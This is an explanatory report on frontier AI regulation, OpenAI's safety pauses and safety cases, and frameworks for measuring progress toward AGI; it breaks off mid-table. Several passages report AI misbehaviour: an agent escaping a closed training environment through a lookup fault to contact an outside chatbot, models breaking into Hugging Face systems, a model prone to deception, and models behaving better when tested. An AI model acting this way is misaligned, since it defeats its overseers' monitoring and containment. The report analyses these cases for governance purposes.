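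OpenAI's *AI policy window*, published in September, asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules would tie legal requirements more closely to the danger, but the law would then depend on capability tests to decide which models it covers, and those tests have score ceilings, leaked test material and scoring errors. The law could avoid some of this problem by using compute to decide which models need testing and test results to decide what happens next.

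### The classified cyber benchmark

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that uses a capability trigger. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that federal agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency leads this work with help from civilian agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*.

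Under the executive order, a developer of a covered model may give the government access for 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. The access arrangement builds on earlier testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had voluntary agreements with the main developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

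The public knows little about what the August deadline produced because, according to Hiscott and colleagues, the White House is not releasing its evaluation framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tasks the framework uses or where it sets the threshold. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 preview to trusted partners that summer at the government's request, so the government seems able to influence releases without compulsion.

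Classification makes measurement more reliable in one way, because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen. But it also prevents the kind of outside review that exposed faults in public coding tests. If the classified benchmark has as many errors as FrontierMath's private problems did, only people with clearance could find out.

### When the developer writes the rules

The strongest evidence that governance lags is that the state laws mainly hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks, note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into their reporting requirements. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that under California's law a company chooses its own rules and then has to follow them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's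 AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI failed to do even that. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that California requires. The framework also covers the European rules, and its four risk categories match those in the EU Code. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for every category. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these do not cover loss of control.

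OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. A court might accept that. But if the allegation is right, the missing assessment concerns one of the risks with the most recent evidence. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

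The dispute also shows that this kind of law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. OpenAI is open to the accusation because it made a specific promise that outsiders could check. If a company had promised only to "assess risks appropriately", it would be much harder to show that it had broken its promise. A company can also change its promises. The Illinois law requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

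Illinois tries to solve part of the problem by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to verification. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, which is an improvement over relying on the public, who see redacted versions. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors often lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience.

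Under the audit requirement, auditors confirm whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could therefore find that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were saturated. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting state laws as a patchwork.

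Voluntary access has been less reliable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he would give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November looked much more restrictive. At the end of September, AI companies also signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives an evaluator no legal claim if a company refuses access.

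OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within days of signing. One of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side. Whoever is right, the case may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, who need insiders' help to know what to ask for.

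### OpenAI's two pauses

In August and September, OpenAI stopped work it had strong commercial reasons to continue. This is the best evidence against the claim that governance lags behind AI capabilities.

OpenAI's August pause followed a written policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and must also have safeguards during development if the model is Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged the cyber risk of its unreleased Astra model to be Critical, and that the policy committed it to pausing at that point. OpenAI stopped some of the model's reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development for safety reasons.

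OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation after more tests. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The capability assessment triggered a rule that changed what the company did, which is how conditional policies are supposed to work.

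However, outsiders had no part in the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after an agent got around the limits of a closed training environment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures. The agent, which was practising web searches, found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took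 about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and added two independent barriers to internet access.

This pause is evidence that monitoring worked, but it provides little evidence about tests before release. OpenAI's test of the environment had evidently missed the fault. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to give the order, and the published timeline does not show how much of the September delay was spent deciding.

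It is also unclear what OpenAI would have needed to see before restarting. The company said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Conditions this general are typical. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an Alignment Forum post about an earlier case, looked for company frameworks that state what must be true before a pause can end. It found almost none, except on protecting model weights, where RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security. The usual condition was that risk had fallen to an "acceptable" level. The post relied on a literature review done with Claude, so it may have missed some frameworks, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also says that more research is needed on which precautions are adequate.

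One proposal cited in the post would require more for resuming than for pausing, so that a company could not restart after a trivial improvement. It would still need a definition of adequate safeguards for each capability.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

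This is a much clearer case of a test affecting a release. OpenAI gave up a new product the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. A company that ran alignment tests only for show would probably not have accepted those consequences. Jackson rejects the idea that the announcement was a publicity stunt, noting that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

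A bad alignment result is also easier to trust than a good one, because a model can behave better when it knows it is being tested. If it still deceives its testers, they have a strong reason to worry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared only seven weeks later, with the release of the next model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time, but passing the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would not be enough to show it, since GPT-6.2 may have recognized that it was being tested.

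Jackson thinks the decision was right but should not have been OpenAI's to make. Whichever company is behind has the most to gain from releasing a risky model, and one cautious developer cannot stop the others. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 anyway, California's attorney general could have acted only if the release broke the law or OpenAI's own framework, and could have sought at most $1 million per violation. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and the federal review was voluntary. The European Commission could have restricted the model in Europe, but it would first have needed evidence of a serious risk, and OpenAI held most of that evidence.

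The shelved release shows that alignment tests can detect a problem and that a developer will sometimes act on one, but not that the public is protected when a developer chooses not to act. The claim that governance lags is largely right about enforcement in the United States. It is weaker in Europe, where enforcement powers exist but are only a few months old.

### Safety cases

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer has to show why an activity is safe instead of waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous.

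OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is harder to reason about than an aircraft because of how new abilities emerge. The framework was still unfinished in September.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company protects models during research, use by staff and release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before staff can use it, and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated systems. Once staff use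 a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

The approach partly avoids the problem METR had with Mythos, because arguing that a model cannot get out of a sealed system requires evidence about the seal, not an upper bound on everything the model can do. That evidence also has limits, since a stronger model may find an exit that today's models missed, as the September incident suggests. After release, the model is no longer sealed in, and the argument depends again on capability and alignment tests. How demanding a safety case is also depends on who can reject it, and for now that person works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

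### Would early laws fix the wrong tests?

A common reason for caution about legislation is that tests become outdated faster than laws do. In 2024, for example, a legislator looking for a respected coding test could easily have written SWE-bench Verified into law. By February 2026, companies would have been legally required to report a score that the test's own co-creator considered misleading, and they would have had a reason to train their models for the test.

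The delay before laws take effect makes this worse. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect about 18 months after the governor signed it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing and proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September.

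The argument is a good reason not to name a benchmark or a passing score in a statute, but it is a weak objection to the four laws, because none of them does that. Their fixed numbers are the compute thresholds, which could become outdated in the same way. Waiting also has risks, as the evidence dilemma shows. Even OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for setting safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities change.

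Laws can also be too vague. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A law can avoid being too vague or too specific by stating what a good test must achieve and letting a regulator update the details. For example, it could require strong elicitation, private tasks and an evaluator the developer did not choose, without naming any test.

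New York may come closest to trying this in the United States. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules under the act. The office could set evaluation standards and revise them every year if it can hire people who know how to test frontier models and if the courts interpret its authority that broadly.

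## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its three-stage test protocol

A regulator who wants to tie rules to general capability needs a way to grade it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a method in two papers. The first, from 2023, divides the path to AGI into levels. The second, from 2026, describes how to compare a system with people on each ability. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, co-wrote both.

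### Levels of skill and breadth

The levels come from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by the next words of its title, "Levels of AGI". The researchers compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

- Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
- Require both breadth and skill. The language models of 2023 could attempt a huge range of tasks but often got them wrong.
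- Include mental tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require a robot body.
- Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Otherwise legal obstacles could delay the arrival of AGI.
- Use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to score automatically.
- Describe stages along the path instead of a single finish line.

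The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, for narrow and general systems. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
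| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is at level 4 in the narrow column. ChatGPT was at level 1 in the general column. It was Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. AlphaGo's higher level does not put it closer to AGI, because playing Go better does not widen the range of tasks it can do.

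A system's general level depends on its performance at *most* cognitive tasks, so one subject cannot settle it, even though FrontierMath scores show that mathematics is no longer a weak point for frontier models. Morris and colleagues do not list those tasks and hesitate to say what proportion a system must pass, although they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%.

A system's level can depend on what proportion of tasks counts as "most", which the definition leaves unspecified. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks. It reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80 of them, the 90th on 60 and the 99th on 40, and does at least as well as an unskilled person on the other 20. The system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means three quarters, and an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*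 (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels, which leaves those decisions to the laboratory that wrote them.

Even so, the levels make some disagreements easier to state. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, so the dispute is partly about which level should be called AGI.

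### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that starts at level 0, where a person does everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI serves as a tool, a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels practical, but people still choose which level to use, so a company could build an AGI and let it work only as a consultant.

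The risks depend on whether people use an AI system as a consultant or as an agent. Morris and colleagues worry that people will trust a consultant's advice too much, and they worry about misaligned goals and the concentration of power with an agent. A regulator therefore cannot judge how dangerous a system is from its capability level without also knowing how people use it.

An AI system can be more autonomous than another but much narrower in what it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates a Waymo self-driving car at 4 out of 5 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 at only 2, even though the car can only drive and the chatbot can translate, give advice and look things up.

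### Five degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, but their grid has only two categories, narrow and general. The narrow column includes both AlphaGo, which can only play Go, and self-driving cars, which have to navigate, follow traffic rules and avoid obstacles.

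Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing *how* general it is. Their scale has a zero for systems that can do nothing useful and five degrees above it:

1. One specific task, with no transfer even to similar ones. AlphaGo is here.
2. A set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving. Waymo's car is here.
3. Several fields that call on different mental abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are here.
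4. The majority of human cognitive fields.
5. All of them.

This is a clear improvement at the narrow end, but it helps less with today's systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and carry out longer plans than ChatGPT-3.5, yet both get a 3. Moving a model from 3 to 4 also requires someone to list the fields of human thought and define success in each, the problem Morris and colleagues left open.

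The original counts for the imaginary system with 100 tasks (80 at the 50th percentile, 60 at the 90th and 40 at the 99th) are more informative than any single level or degree, which discards some of that information.

### Ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose deciding what to test by dividing human cognition into ten faculties, rather than listing every task. They draw the faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of these faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

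| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the senses or text | Recognising an object in a picture |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Moving a mouse to the right button |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
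| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out what follows from two facts |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Dropping a habit that no longer works |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Finding the rule behind a new puzzle |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to others | Working out what someone else believes |

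Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the other faculties. Distinguishing between faculties helps identify why a system fails. An assistant that never takes in a new office rule has a learning problem, but if it follows the rule for a week and then forgets it, the problem is memory.

Some of the abilities are dangerous as well as useful. Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion among social skills, so a system could score higher on social cognition by getting better at lying. The score would not show how often the system lies, a propensity that the researchers say needs separate tests.

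### From tests to a profile

The protocol has three stages. In the first, evaluators test the system on a broad set of tasks for every faculty. Each task should isolate a particular ability, so that evaluators can tell what caused a low score. The tasks should be kept private, because leaked answers inflate scores. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results, since even private tasks can contain errors, as FrontierMath's did. Tasks should range from easy to challenging for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. Their format should also vary, because the way a question is presented may by itself raise or lower a system's score.

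The second stage is to give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they set this minimum because many real tasks require knowledge that people develop through schooling.

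This changes what a percentile means, because the 2023 levels compare a system only with skilled people. If 5% of adults could program, a system that programmed slightly worse than all of them but better than everyone else would be at the 95th percentile of the general sample and at the bottom of the skilled one. The 99th percentile under the protocol can therefore be a much lower standard than Exceptional in the 2023 grid, especially for specialised skills.

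Testing whether a system reaches the top percentiles also requires a large sample of people. If a system outperforms 99 people in a random sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true percentile runs from about 95 to almost 100. If it outperforms 990 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 98.2 and 99.5.

In the third stage, evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile. Evaluators could simply combine the task scores for each faculty, or use item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Either way, they should report the uncertainty, which comes from badly designed tasks, tests that measure the wrong ability, and random variation when a system repeats a task.

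Burnell and colleagues give three example profiles and say what each would justify:

- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten.** The system can match at least half of the sample across the faculties and will probably do well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** The system can match almost anyone in the sample. Because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, evaluators should investigate further before drawing conclusions.

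The first description would also fit most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be 9%. The other 91% still manage in real life, so a score slightly below the median, such as the 48th percentile, is not a serious weakness, though a score far below it may be.

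Requiring a system to pass on all ten faculties also magnifies measurement error. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on every faculty, and each measurement has a standard error of five points. The system has an 84% chance of scoring above the median on any one faculty. If the errors are independent, its chance of doing so on all ten is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so the profile would usually show at least one weakness that does not exist.

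Like a benchmark, a profile can saturate. Once two systems outperform everyone in the sample, their percentiles no longer show which is better.

### What an average conceals

A system that outperforms 99% of people on nine faculties and 30% on the tenth would average 92.1%, almost the same as a system that outperforms 92% on all ten. Under the protocol, the first system has a significant weakness, while the second is well above the median on every faculty.

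The difference could matter a great deal at work. If the uneven system is weak in learning, it might write an excellent report but repeat a mistake its manager corrected days earlier. If it is weak in metacognition, it might give wrong answers confidently and fail to ask for help. An employer would need different precautions in each case, even though the average would be the same.

Averaging standard scores can hide the weakness even more. Psychologists often use these scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is from the mean. On a bell curve, the 99th percentile has a standard score of 2.33 and the 30th has a score of −0.52. The uneven system's average is then 2.04, which corresponds to about the 98th percentile on a single faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a competing score, also averages ten equally weighted components.

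Reporting only the lowest result would also mislead, because "30%" alone suggests a system that is weak at everything. Even at the 30th percentile, a system outperforms nearly a third of the sample, including many people with demanding jobs. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. Until they do, the profile is more useful for locating a weakness than for predicting its effects on those tasks.

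### The missing tests

Evaluators cannot carry out the first stage properly with existing benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues identify large gaps in tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are fully public, so models may have trained on them.

To fill the gaps, Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions. Entrants had a month to design tests for the four neglected faculties or for executive functions. One winner, writing as zxsimon, describes how hard it was to design them in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*.

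zxsimon and a partner won a prize for Turn Bench, a collection of simple games that test executive functions. In one type of game, the player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through, and the player may need a new plan. In one run, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it must finish what it had started.

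This is a good example of a specific weakness because the model identified the error but did not change course. But Turn Bench is far below the protocol's standard for human baselines, as only five people tried the games. Even if a system had outperformed all five, and they were a random sample, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that it outperformed more than about 55% of people. zxsimon also doubts that success at the games would carry over to real work, and wonders whether the models were making their best effort.

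nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* also reports that commenters on a technology forum accused one of the contest's winners of submitting AI-generated work. The article is an opinion piece on a trade site and gives little evidence. Even if the accusation is right, a test that AI helped to write could still be valid, but independent auditors would need to check the tasks to confirm this.

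Google DeepMind has since released a different kind of test, Humanity's First Exam, which aims to find out whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The test was introduced in November and has 544 easy prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The prompts come in families of four, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

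Repeated easy questions are useful for the protocol because they expose random failures that a single difficult question can miss. But the exam mostly tests basic skills such as counting, reading and following directions, so it probably does little to fill the gaps in learning or social cognition.

### Testing a model or the system around it

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and a model without its tools may perform very differently from the product people use.

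Tools and scaffolds make it harder to isolate a faculty. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. A better scaffold can also raise the score, much as a calculator improves a person's arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues say that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools as the system.

That makes the comparison fairer but creates a problem when one of the tools is another AI model. People in the baseline could use it too, and their scores would rise as it improved, so a system could become much more capable and stay at the same percentile. Morris and colleagues had already asked whether people should have AI help, and suggested that the answer depends on the task. For a self-driving car, for instance, they prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern safety aids.

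Evaluators could publish one profile of the model with tools, which would be more useful to customers, and one without, which would better reflect the model's own abilities. Each would need a matching human baseline, which would add to the cost.

### Whether human faculties suit machines

A test that measures one ability in people can measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of 50 digits tests a person's memory, but a model with the digits in its prompt only needs to copy them. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests borrowed from psychology might lack construct validity for computers.

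Reading is also hard to compare with human performance, because people take in text through sight or touch, while language models receive it directly as tokens. Burnell and colleagues accept that this ability has no exact human equivalent. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. Machines can also have senses that people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Performance with these senses can't be scored as a percentile of a sample of adults.

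zxsimon finds it strange to describe language models as having cognitive abilities at all. In zxsimon's view, the comparison with people works only roughly, and only if one ignores what happens inside each of them. Burnell and colleagues' approach partly avoids this objection by measuring what a system accomplishes and leaving the mechanism open. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) also starts from human cognition, but translates its concepts into a form meant to suit language models.

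Researchers could test the choice of faculties by giving the same systems the cognitive tests and a varied set of real jobs. If the ten faculty scores predicted success at those jobs better than ordinary benchmarks did, they would be useful even if machines think nothing like people. If systems with low attention scores did well at jobs that demand close attention, either the test or the faculty would need revising.

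### Results so far

The three profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe imaginary systems. As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a completed profile of a real system.

Other researchers have begun to use the framework's vocabulary. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes software for regulating the emotional reactions of AI agents and relates it to all ten faculties. In a test of social stress, the software made agents less reactive in 15 of 16 cases. However, the result has no human baseline, and the paper's chart of the faculties shows how much the software contributes to each one rather than the agent's ability. The paper therefore provides no basis for placing an agent at any percentile.

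Google DeepMind's leaders already write as though AGI is close. Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduced the DeepMind Institute, the company's forum for essays on AGI, with the words "As we near AGI". Other evidence may support this view, but nobody can check it against the protocol Legg helped write until someone tests a real system with it. Google DeepMind should not be the only holder of the private tasks, because it also develops Gemini and would have an advantage like the one OpenAI had on FrontierMath.

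## The AGI score built on human intelligence tests

Google DeepMind has not yet published a profile of a real system, but a rival framework already has scores for two models. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

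Versatility is the range of a system's abilities, and proficiency is how good it is at each. Full marks represent someone who has mastered every area tested, a higher standard than a university degree. The score leaves out physical skills and the specialised knowledge that jobs require, so it does not directly predict which jobs AI could take over.

### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

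The framework adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the theory, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues drop those three, merge some of the others, and treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate domains. This leaves ten domains, each worth 10% of the score.

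The equal weights reflect uncertainty about which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning scores predict performance on other mental tests well, but they might not in AI systems. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. If memory storage and retrieval were merged into one, leaving nine domains, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61%.

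### How a system earns points

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each with its own points and tests. For science, a system earns both available points by getting the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. For induction, it solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the rule behind a pattern. The puzzles are given once in words and once in pictures, and each version earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people or two for reaching the 90th.

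The memory storage tests must take place in a new session, without outside tools. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. A system earns four retrieval points only if it makes up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

Some pass marks come from measurements of people, such as the 5.83% human error rate that a system must beat when transcribing clear speech. Others are round numbers, such as 80% on several vision tests. Burnell and colleagues' protocol would require giving the whole set of tests to one sample of people, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not report doing so.

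The framework also lets graders judge many abilities by hand and replace old tests with better ones. This makes it less vulnerable to leaked answers and saturation, but two graders can give the same model different scores, and scores from different years may be based on different questions.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
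| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5's lowest score was zero out of ten for memory storage. It scored three out of ten for speed because it was slow at tasks involving images, sound or a mouse pointer, although it read, wrote and calculated quickly. It scored four out of ten each for working memory, retrieval and vision.

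The pass marks can hide progress. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. Neither model would reach the 80% pass mark. The two points for visual reasoning also require passing four other tests, including one on reading clocks, so a model could improve greatly at most of these tasks and still get neither point.

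No 2026 model appears to have an official score. The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November 2026, still uses the 2025 paper's scores.

GPT-5 scored zero out of one on adaptation, a small part of the AGI score that tests whether a model can work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports newer scores on that benchmark of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

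AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The official adaptation test is a card-sorting task, so the ARC-AGI-3 result does not establish whether Astra would pass it. Even if it did, this large improvement would add only one percentage point to its AGI score.

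### Is a system without memory 90% of the way there?

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would have a simple average of 90%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use the simple average but recognise that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

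The geometric mean has the opposite problem, because it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. The table shows how both totals change when one domain's score varies and the other nine stay at 100%.

| Memory storage | Simple average | Geometric mean |
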